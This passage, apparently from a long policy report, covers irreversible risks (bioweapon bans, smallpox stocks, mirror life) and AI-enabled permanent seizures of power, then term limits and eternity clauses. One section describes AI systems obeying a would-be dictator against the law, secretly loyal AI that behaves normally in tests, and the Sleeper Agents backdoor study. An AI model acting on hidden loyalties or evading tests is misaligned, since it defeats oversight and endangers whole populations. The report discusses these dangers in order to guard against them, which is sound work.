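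The problem gets worse as more teams become able to act. Suppose each team that considers a harmful project has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is worth doing. With ten teams that make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With fifty teams, it is over 99 percent.

The ten teams could agree on a rule before anyone acts. In this table, each team also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful project.

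| Who must approve | Harmful project goes ahead | Useful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of the ten | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| All ten | Almost 0% | 35% |

A majority vote works well for both kinds of project. Requiring unanimity prevents nearly every harmful project but also blocks about two-thirds of the useful ones, because the most pessimistic team decides.

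*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A careful bidder allows for this, and a careful scientist can do the same. Suppose a project is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and a team with the error rates above concludes that it is useful. Based on that judgement alone, the chance that the project is useful is 90 percent. If the team learns that two equally competent teams considered the project and declined it, the chance falls to 10 percent.

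Bostrom and his co-authors therefore propose a principle of conformity, on which people in this position should be less ready to act alone and might, for example, defer to a vote or a shared institution. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority, and it quotes their concession that history does not clearly favour the principle. This is a good objection to applying the principle everywhere. But societies survived the mavericks who were wrong and could keep what the others achieved, so that record is weak evidence about a project where a single mistake would destroy society.

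### Prohibition, with and without inspectors

A government that fears a weapon can forbid people to make it, threaten whoever uses it, or find a way to make it harmless. A ban closes the most options, since it rules out making the weapon and often the research that leads to it.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would be unrealistic and so damaging that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up a few especially dangerous lines of research. Even for these, he regards secrecy as a stopgap because other people can rediscover what a government suppresses. Restricting materials works better, but only if they are rare. Plutonium is hard to make, which has helped the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but much of the equipment for making biological weapons also makes vaccines and beer.

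The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a ban has no means of checking compliance. It came into force on 26 March 1975 and was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to UN News' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). The treaty created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, secretly went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

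Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The treaty still has no inspectorate. SBS reports that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, counts state-sponsored biological weapons programmes among the developments that increase the risk of biological catastrophe.

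Under the Biological Weapons Convention, no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. But for nearly two decades the treaty mainly restrained countries that chose to comply, while the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, though these might not have caught the programme either. An unverified ban can fail without outsiders knowing. This is especially dangerous for a weapon that could end future choice, because its use could be the first clear sign that the ban had failed.

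### Deterrence leaves the option open

Deterrence is meant to make using a weapon so unattractive that nobody will, but it leaves the weapon in existence, and the threat often depends on keeping similar weapons ready. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them.

Deterrence has some advantages over prohibition. Rivals who distrust each other can practise it without inspectors, and it can work when both already have the weapon. Many strategists credit it with keeping the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war, especially after both sides had missile submarines that could survive a first strike.

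Deterrence also depends on technical facts that may change. If somebody found an easy way to track nuclear-armed submarines, each side might see an advantage in attacking first. And threats do not prevent accidents or deter people who do not mind dying.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is weak evidence about the long run. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 percent each year, the world would have about a two in three chance of avoiding one for eighty years, but war would almost certainly come eventually if the risk stayed constant. Deterrence may be the best a government can do for a few decades while it looks for something safer.

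### Defence, which might make bans unnecessary

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued for the third approach in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and software that is much harder to hack.

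A perfect defence would still remove the option of ending all future choice by killing everyone, but nobody would have to close any line of research.

Defence also avoids several weaknesses of prohibition and deterrence. It doesn't depend on attackers being rational, and it protects against accidental releases as well as attacks. Ventilation that stops an engineered virus also stops influenza, so people benefit even if the attack never comes. No government has to agree to a treaty or trust its rivals to keep one. For once, it helps that any one actor can go ahead alone, because a single enthusiastic team can develop a vaccine that everyone else gave up on.

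A defence against disease can stop an outbreak without being perfect. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air, testing and vaccines together prevent more than two-thirds of those infections, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average and the outbreak dies out.

Buterin's case is partly political. He thinks places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, find it easier to stay free, while people who are easy to attack tend to look for a powerful protector. On his view, a world with good defences would need less central control and fewer officials with the power to decide what others may build.

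Bostrom had proposed part of this earlier, calling it differential technological development. He wants people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. The order can matter even if people eventually invent everything they can. But Bostrom doesn't think this solves the problem if protection remains much harder than destruction once both technologies are fully developed. For those cases he considers intensive surveillance and stronger global governance, which bring dangers of their own.

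How well a defence works depends on how much damage a single successful attack can do. Suppose there are a thousand attacks and a defence stops 99.9 percent of them. If each successful attack kills a thousand people, the defence reduces deaths from a million to about a thousand. If any successful attack would kill everyone, the same defence leaves a 63 percent chance that everyone dies.

Attack may also be faster than defence. A defender has to recognise a new pathogen, develop a treatment, make billions of doses and distribute them, while the pathogen spreads by itself. Defences such as medicines and air filters also mostly protect people, and would not work for a whole ecosystem such as a rainforest.

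Even a very successful defence can lapse. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026), before a global vaccination campaign eliminated the disease. Because the campaign succeeded, governments stopped routine vaccination. Most younger people today therefore have no immunity, although the virus still exists.

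### The last stocks of smallpox

When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, a few laboratories still had live virus. The official stocks are now at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a state laboratory in Russia. Grant reports in *WHO punts on smallpox* that the original plan was to destroy them in 1993.

That date passed. According to WHO, in 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, chose June 1999. In 1999 it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it let the laboratories keep the virus for further research without setting a new date for destruction. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Assembly asked for a major review of the research in 2007 and, after discussing the review in 2011, reaffirmed its earlier decisions, again without setting a date.

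By 2024 the discussion had largely turned to supervision. According to the People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, members of WHO's Executive Board asked for regular inspections and continued information about the smallpox virus. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta repository in April and May 2026, as they do every two years.

Both sides can say they are preserving options. People who want to keep the virus point out that researchers may need it to test vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tools, and that nobody can reverse its destruction. People who want to destroy it reply that an escape could close off far more options than the loss of a research tool would. They add that once the official stocks were gone, no laboratory would have a legitimate reason to possess the virus.

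If the World Health Assembly keeps the smallpox virus this year, it can still destroy it next year, but not the other way round, so waiting appears to preserve more options at every meeting. The same reasoning applied in 1993 and will still apply in 2093. Meanwhile, the risk of an escape adds up. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 a year (an invented figure), the risk over the 33 years since 1993 would have been about 1 in 300. Delegates who intend to destroy the stocks therefore need to decide in advance which research results would be enough to go ahead.

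DNA synthesis has changed the argument over destroying the smallpox stocks. In 2018 Canadian scientists published their reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. If a capable laboratory can rebuild smallpox too, destroying the stocks would no longer put the virus permanently out of reach. Opponents of destruction often make this point, but it also weakens their own case, because researchers who later needed the virus could recreate it.

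Asher describes six forgotten smallpox samples that turned up in a US laboratory, and nobody knows how many others exist. Foreclosing smallpox would now require controlling its synthesis and searching old freezers, as well as burning the two official stocks under supervision.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for dangerous research that recreates an eradicated or extinct biological agent. It does not outlaw such research for people who pay for it themselves. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require further legislation.

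A smallpox release probably would not end later generations' ability to choose. The disease killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it, so it would have to infect at least half of the world's population to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent killed. Vaccine stockpiles make that unlikely. The case for destroying the remaining virus stocks is based on the lives at risk and has little to do with later generations' choices.

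### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove. Mirror life would consist of organisms built entirely from the opposite versions. Nobody has made such an organism. The danger is that immune systems may fail to recognise mirror bacteria, as may the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

Scientists raised this danger in *Science* as early as 1992, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, but this had little effect on research for decades. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers a 2018 US National Science Foundation workshop where 80 or 90 specialists discussed creating mirror cells. None of them thought it was a bad idea, he says in DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes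 a February 2019 gathering of about 30 people that reached a similar conclusion. The foundation then awarded three million dollars for work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't explain this, because there was no lone optimist. Everyone made the same mistake, if it was one, and a vote would have approved the project unanimously. The calculation that makes voting look so effective assumes that people err independently, but specialists with the same training and ambition often don't. Scrutiny from people with a different job helped. Ornes reports that someone in the biosecurity group at the funder Open Philanthropy suggested looking into the risks, and that the organisation began funding research on biosecurity, including mirror life, in 2019.

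In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published their warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Adamala and several of the others had hoped to help create mirror life, but the group now argued that nobody should make mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes this passage and gives much of the reasoning behind it. Few existing antibiotics would work against mirror organisms. Researchers might develop new treatments for people, but protecting every vulnerable species and the wider environment would probably be impossible.

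If that is correct, mirror life is close to the worst case for defensive acceleration. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Glass said that none of the authors had come up with a countermeasure they thought would save the biosphere. Deterrence also fails because many of the people likely to make mirror life would be well-meaning scientists who expected to contain it.

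That leaves prohibition, and a RAND report argues that it has to come early. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND therefore recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and combine shared norms with monitoring and verification. It also opposes secrecy, arguing that the necessary skills and materials are already spread around the world.

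WHO expects the capability to be at least a decade away and to require large investments. A ban is easier to enforce when few groups have the money and skill to attempt the project, but that advantage will shrink as the science improves.

By late 2026 several institutions had proposed limits on mirror life, but there was no binding international ban. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes the situation after a meeting in Singapore at the end of September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief in March. According to the United Nations University's summary, *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, the board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and asked for a global forum to define red lines. The US funding policy of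 July also covers mirror organisms, but many of the restrictions do not cover private funding.

Scientists also disagree about where a ban should begin. Mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. Some scientists would start the ban at the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. That ban would be easier to maintain than one on only the finished organism, but it would rule out more useful research. Banning only the finished organism would let scientists get within one experiment of creating it.

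### Banning the wrong thing

The scientists may be wrong about mirror life. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would have a severe competitive disadvantage and not survive well. According to a summary from the US National Academies, significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and views differ. A ban would make part of this disagreement permanent, because nobody can fully test how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild without making one.

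People sometimes have to decide anyway. Let p be the chance that a technology really would cause a catastrophe, L the loss if it did, and B the benefit people would give up by banning it if it were harmless. Assume that the ban works and that without it someone will develop the technology. The ban is then better on average if

pL > (1 − p)B.

The probability must exceed about 0.1 percent if L is 1,000 times B, and about 9 percent if L is only ten times B. B is unusually small for mirror life. WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition, and it expects chemical methods to supply enough mirror molecules for medicine.

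The formula's weakness is that if L is the whole future of humanity, almost any p above zero will justify a ban, and it is easy to imagine a scenario that supplies one. But a ban can also cause catastrophes, for example by preventing the discovery of a vaccine or a new kind of defence. Suppose it raises the chance of some other, equally bad catastrophe by q. The right-hand side then becomes (1 − p)B + qL, and when L is enormous the ban is justified only if p is greater than q. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that the technology is more dangerous than doing without it, not just that it could cause a catastrophe.

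Early fears about the atomic bomb provide an example of useful evidence. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 did not. The physicists could discover that the fear was mistaken because they had a specific mechanism to examine.

Calculations can also underestimate the danger. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons (with a range of 4 to 8). The bomb yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in that calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. So an estimate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening deserves little trust if there is a one in a thousand chance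 that the reasoning behind it is flawed.

Before supporting a permanent ban, people should ask for a specific mechanism of harm whose parts have been checked separately, and for a serious search for defences that found none. They should also consider who is convinced of the danger. Adamala and her colleagues are more credible because some of them gave up their own research goal, although a field where everyone was once enthusiastic could also become too united in fear. Whoever proposes the ban should say which findings would show it to be unnecessary. For mirror life, some of that evidence could come from non-living molecules, without anyone creating an organism.

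The US policy handles part of this uncertainty by refusing funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous and sending research that only might meet it to an independent review body. The policy also says that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical countermeasures. These provisions make the government less likely to stop useful work by mistake, as long as the reviewers can recognise dangerous research.

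A mistaken ban may be hard to notice because people don't know which medicines it kept from being invented. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous new microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following year and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which regulators later relaxed. By 1982 the same methods were producing human insulin for people with diabetes. If the pause had been permanent, the biologists might still believe it had prevented a catastrophe.

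## Permanent seizures of power and the rules meant to prevent them

Constitution writers have tried for more than two centuries to stop rulers from keeping power for good, so bans on permanent rule, unlike a ban on mirror life, have a track record, though a mixed one. Where the rules have worked, it is often because a would-be dictator needed soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them refused to help. Advanced AI could make those people unnecessary.

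### Why no seizure of power has been permanent so far

If nobody can ever remove a dictator, the people he rules may survive, but he alone chooses their future. This would end choice for all of humanity only if he controlled the entire world or could defeat everyone outside his territory. A permanent dictatorship in one country would be terrible for the people there, but people elsewhere could still choose among many futures.

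Past dictators faced three limits, the first of which was death. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, picked Juan Carlos as his successor and boasted that he had left everything "tied up, and well tied". He died in November 1975, and in June 1977 Spain held free elections with the new king's support.

Dictators have also depended on other people's cooperation. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The government had thousands of armed police and soldiers in the city, but local commanders held them back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

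Finally, dictators have had rivals abroad. Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January 1979, after less than four years.

Each limit makes the others harder to escape. When a ruler grows old, his generals start courting the likely successor. If he replaces capable generals with obedient ones, his neighbours can beat his army more easily.

### How AI could remove these limits

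In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, could remove these limits:

1. *Preserving the goals.* Successors have always reinterpreted a dead ruler's wishes. Computers can store a detailed description of those wishes, or an AI system that shares them, and copy it exactly.
2. *Carrying them out.* AI systems that reliably pursue the goals could replace the officials, police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse.
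3. *Preventing drift.* If one of these systems starts to change, the others can restore it from an earlier copy. They can also consult preserved originals about cases that the founders never foresaw.
4. *Surviving disasters and enemies.* Copies in many places protect the institution from accidents. If it starts out with overwhelming economic and military power, it has no rival able to overthrow it.

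They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

The first step is the least speculative, because engineers already correct errors in stored data. Suppose a ruler's instructions exist in five copies, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year, computers compare the copies and repair any that differ from the majority. The instructions are lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. With eleven copies, six must fail together, and the chance of that happening even once in a trillion years is about 0.05 percent. (This assumes that the copies fail independently, which they would not if somebody sabotaged the software that compares them.)

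The other steps depend on things nobody can do yet. AI systems would have to pursue their owner's goals reliably, which is an unsolved technical problem, and the institution would have to become dominant before it could defend its position. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore addresses what is technically feasible much more than what is likely. But a ruler would not need all of this at once if each stage of power lasted long enough to prepare the next, as in MacAskill's concept of lock-in escape velocity.

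In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could get that power and describe three dangers.

A president could try to seize power permanently by replacing human soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Human officers can refuse an illegal order, as many have during coups, but these systems would carry it out. He might not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

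Another danger is that a company executive or a foreign spy could train an AI system to be secretly loyal to a person or group while behaving normally in tests. If the army and the civil service then buy the system, that person or group gains influence over both. The loyalty could also spread to later systems if AI helps to build its own successors. Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour is hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. However, the researchers had put it there deliberately, and responding to a stated year is far simpler than carrying out a plan to take over a government.

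The remaining danger is that the leaders of an AI project can use its best systems before anyone else can. With enough computing power, they could set vast numbers of copies to work on hacking, military strategy or new weapons without outsiders knowing the systems existed.

All three dangers reduce the number of people needed to seize power. Suppose a coup needs 200 officers, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it or refusing at the decisive moment. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody spoils the plan is less than 2 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the coup needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Each additional participant in a conspiracy makes it more likely that someone will prevent a disaster, which is the opposite of the effect in the unilateralist's curse.

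Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, to check them for secret loyalties, and to share access to the strongest ones so that no small group has sole use of them. They want governments to require military AI to follow the law and to divide control over it. These rules would close off the option of an AI-assisted coup to everyone, including the elected leaders who approve them.

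No one has carried out a coup in this way. AI that gives advice is much less useful to a plotter than AI that can control the streets by force. A successful plotter would still have to contend with other countries, unless the plotter's own country had a large lead in AI.

### Militant democracy

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937), Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled to the United States, argued that democracies were letting fascists use free speech, free assembly and the right to stand for election to destroy democracy. He described fascism as a technique for gaining power. He surveyed laws that other European countries had passed in self-defence, such as bans on party militias and political uniforms, and urged democracies to defend themselves as forcefully as fascists attacked them.

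On 23 March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The act got the two-thirds majority it needed, by 444 votes to 94, after the authorities had arrested or driven out the Communist members. The vote was a case of Popper's paradox of democracy, in which a majority chooses to hand power to a tyrant, although intimidation makes it a poor example of a free choice. The act had an expiry date, but a parliament without an opposition later extended it.

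West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, gave the Constitutional Court the power to ban parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, although the Communists had won only 2.2 percent of the vote at the last election. In 2017 it found the aims of the far-right NPD unconstitutional but declined to ban the party because it had no realistic prospect of achieving them. This later standard gives harmless extremists more freedom but risks leaving the court to act too late.

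Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law is an eternity clause, meaning that it permanently prohibits certain constitutional changes. Even a unanimous parliament may not amend the constitution to abolish the division into federal states, the protection of human dignity, or the principle that all public authority comes from the people. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, their editorial on unamendable rules in Europe, call Article 79(3) perhaps the most famous eternity clause.

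In this report's terms, Article 79(3) is permanent but not fully irrevocable. Article 146 provides that the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether that constitution would have to keep the protected principles. Article 79(3) also does not list itself among the things parliament may not change. A government reading the clause literally could try to repeal it and then abolish democracy, but most German lawyers hold that the clause implicitly protects itself.

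It is hard to tell how much protection Article 79(3) provides. The Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under it, which could mean that the article deters dangerous amendments or that hardly anyone with a large enough majority has wanted one.

### Term limits and their record

Constitutional clauses that cannot be amended have become common. The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions and found unamendable provisions in 212 of them, about 29 percent. The share was 17 percent for constitutions written before 1945, 27 percent for those written between 1945 and 1988, and 54 percent for later ones. Many of these provisions protect a republican form of government, and some protect presidential term limits.

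Most presidential term limits have no such special protection, but they have the same purpose. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues explain in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) that a president who stays for many terms can fill courts and agencies with loyal appointees until the whole government answers to him. His fame and control of office also give him an unfair advantage in elections. Even dictatorships can benefit from a limit, because ambitious politicians have less reason to plan a coup if they expect the top job to become free.

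A third term does not itself end future choice, so a term limit fails the strict target test. It does defend against slow entrenchment, and it helps that the rule is simple enough for anyone to see when a president's time is up. Versteeg and her co-authors point out that China's government routinely violates its constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending the document, but did amend it so that Xi Jinping could serve more than ten years.

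Versteeg and colleagues surveyed 234 presidents in 106 countries whose last permitted term ended between 2000 and August 2018. They found that about a third tried to stay in office, or about half if the world's strongest democracies are excluded. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and the rest used other methods.

| Method | How often it failed |
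|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 percent of attempts |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | Never |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | Once |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | Two-thirds of attempts |
| Delay the election | About a third of attempts |

About a third of the presidents who tried to stay past their term limit failed. If a third of those who reach the limit try to stay, then about two in nine get past it. A country with that average risk would have a 28 percent chance of seeing five such presidents in a row leave on time.

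Compliance with term limits varies widely between countries. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, found that leaders in consolidated democracies obey the limits remarkably often. The limits may not be the cause, because presidents in those countries also face a free press, strong parties and voters who expect them to leave. Mulholland (2025), in *The Twice and Future President*, describes how "Trump 2028" merchandise and Donald Trump's own remarks revived the American debate about a third term. The Twenty-Second Amendment forbids anyone to be *elected* president more than twice, but lawyers disagree about whether a former president could return by another route, such as the vice presidency.

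Courts rarely stopped presidents from staying in office. In the survey, only Colombia's Constitutional Court did so, blocking a third term for Álvaro Uribe. Niger's court tried in 2009, but President Mamadou Tandja dissolved it. Courts much more often helped presidents stay, and played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts.

Honduras had one of the world's strictest presidential term limits. Its 1982 constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. Officials who proposed changing this rule were to lose their posts at once and stay out of public office for ten years, and another article prohibited amending the ban. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, whose opponents accused him of planning to lift the ban.

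In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Honduran Supreme Court set aside the ban on presidential re-election. It reasoned that the ban violated rights to free expression and political participation that Honduras had accepted in human rights treaties. Former president Rafael Callejas and a group of legislators had brought the cases, but the ruling also helped the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández. He had led Congress in 2012, when it dismissed four of the chamber's five judges. Hernández won a disputed election in 2017 and stayed in office until 2022.

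The judges had used an argument about protecting rights to override a rule meant to protect democracy. Bolivia's constitutional court did the same for Evo Morales in 2017, a year after voters had rejected a change to the term limit in a referendum. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded that presidents have no human right to indefinite re-election, too late to affect either decision. Because judges interpret even unamendable clauses, a president who controls them can get around a term limit without amending the constitution.

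Popular protest had a better record. Versteeg and her co-authors attribute most failed attempts to stay past the term limit to widespread resistance. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned the parliament building as legislators prepared to lift the limit, and President Blaise Compaoré resigned the next day. A public attempt to amend the constitution gives students, unions, clergy and rival parties something to oppose together.

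Many presidents who got past a term limit later lost power anyway. Algeria's Abdelaziz Bouteflika had the limit removed in 2008 and resigned during mass protests in 2019. Morales resigned the same year, after protests over his re-election and a call from the head of the army to step down. These presidents faced the same limits as earlier dictators, above all the need for soldiers who would obey them. If a president could rely on machines to police the streets and run the ministries, protests like those that brought down Compaoré or Bouteflika might have little effect. So the record of term limits is less reassuring about a world with advanced AI than about the past.

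Presidents might be more willing to leave office if term limits barred them only temporarily. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey such a limit because they can hope to return. While they are out of office, other parties have a chance to grow stronger. Russia had such a limit, but Vladimir Putin made Dmitry Medvedev president for four years, kept control as prime minister and then returned to the presidency. Most presidents who tried to rule through a chosen successor failed, but Putin's success shows that a temporary exit protects later choice only if the president really gives up power.

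### Whether one generation may bind the next

Every rule against permanent power restrains later voters as well as later rulers. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to do this. On 6 September 1789 he wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but do not own it outright. His argument had four steps:

1. The dead have no rights over the earth.
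2. One generation therefore has no more authority over the next than one country has over another.
3. According to the mortality tables of his day, half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, so the majority that had agreed to a law would no longer exist.
4. Every law and constitution should therefore lapse after 19 years.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repealing a law is harder than letting it lapse, because assemblies represent people imperfectly and factions and bribery get in the way. He also wanted limits on presidents, and according to Versteeg and her co-authors, he considered their absence one of the biggest defects of the US Constitution.

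Madison replied in February 1790 that a country whose laws kept expiring would be dangerous to live in. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and a government might lapse before people had agreed on a new one. Some debts also pay for things that later generations benefit from, such as the American War of Independence, and he thought it fair to ask those generations to help repay them.

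Madison's deeper objection was that regular votes could not secure everyone's consent. Young people come of age every day, so even a vote every 19 years would bind many people who had taken no part in it. Majority rule itself depends on an earlier agreement that majorities may bind minorities. He concluded that any lasting society has to treat people as consenting to its laws if they do not object.

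Tacit consent is plausible only if objecting can make a difference. People can campaign against an ordinary law, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept it, but silence under an irrevocable rule is almost no evidence of acceptance. Madison's argument from tacit consent therefore supports durable rules better than irrevocable ones, and it does not support a permanent dictatorship.

Modern defenders of constitutional limits often describe them as precommitments, an idea that the political theorist Jon Elster developed in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards the rocks. In the same way, voters who fear they will one day fall for a charismatic leader can ban third terms in advance. Ginsburg and colleagues describe term limits this way, as a people's restriction on its own ability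 to keep a popular leader.

Elster later doubted the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses at the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he observed that constitution makers are often trying to bind other people, such as political opponents or later generations, whereas Ulysses bound himself. The US Constitution still binds Americans today, though its framers have been dead for almost two hundred years.

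Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, offered a different defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He compared constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which limit what a speaker may do but make it possible to say anything. Voters cannot choose a government until somebody has settled who may vote, when, and how to count the votes. If each generation had to settle these rules from scratch, it would have less time and power to decide anything else. On this view, a rule that guarantees the next election lets later generations do more, even though they did not choose the rule.

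Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) to comparing constitutional limits with Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses knows he will be out of his mind, whereas citizens disagree about rights while thinking clearly. Waldron imagines a woman who wavers about religion. In a period of firm belief, she locks up her theology books and asks a friend to keep the key. When she later wants to read and think again, it is hard to see why the friend should refuse to return it. A constitution that stops people from reconsidering a disputed right likewise permanently favors one side of an honest disagreement.

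Waldron thinks that if a people wanted to experiment with dictatorship, democratic principles might give others a reason to let them, though the result would not be a democracy. But people can end an experiment, so a ban on *permanent* rule, which resembles Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts, would still allow one. Waldron's argument has more force against entrenched rules on subjects such as property or religion, where people can keep disagreeing and voting whichever side wins.

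In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai takes up Jefferson's complaint about rule by the dead. His general answer is that an unamendable clause restricts only those who use the amendment procedure. The dead do not really rule the people, he argues, because the people as a whole keep a more basic power to replace the constitution.

This answer makes unamendable clauses easier to justify but also easier to evade. Niger's 1999 constitution made its presidential term limit unamendable, so in 2009 President Tandja held a referendum on a new constitution without one. Soldiers overthrew him six months later. In the survey by Versteeg and her co-authors, writing a new constitution was the only method of evading term limits that never failed. Designers of a ban on permanent power must either leave people free to replace the constitution, which an ambitious president may exploit, or try to prevent replacement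 and bind later generations completely.

### Unamendable clauses that protect the wrong things

Constitution makers can put any arrangement beyond amendment, including a bad one. In March 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have prohibited any later amendment giving Congress power to abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent civil war, but the war began within weeks, and too few states ratified the amendment. If it had taken effect, opponents of slavery would have had to remove or evade the clause before they could lawfully amend the constitution to abolish slavery nationally.

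In *Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism* (2021), the constitutional scholar Silvia Suteu shows that clauses meant to protect democracy can also protect exclusionary arrangements. For example, an unamendable commitment to a unitary state or a single official language can prevent a minority from ever winning recognition through ordinary politics. Morocco's constitution does not allow amendments to its provisions on Islam or the monarchy.

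In 2008, 411 of the 550 members of Turkey's parliament voted for constitutional changes that would have let women wear headscarves at universities. The Constitutional Court struck the changes down because they conflicted with the unamendable principle of secularism. Supporters saw the ruling as a defence of the republic against religious domination. For women who wore headscarves, it meant that even a very large majority in parliament could not give them the right to wear them at university.

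Countries often adopt eternity clauses just after a dictatorship or a war, when few people have practised democratic politics. *Transitional Constitutional Unamendability?* (Halmai 2019) considers whether such clauses can help when a small elite writes the constitution in a country with little constitutional culture. New democracies may need protection most at that point, but that is also when their founders are most able to protect themselves. Unlike a clause that names an official faith, a clause that guarantees regular elections leaves later citizens a way to challenge the founders' other decisions.

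### Whether a leading state could give up the power to dominate

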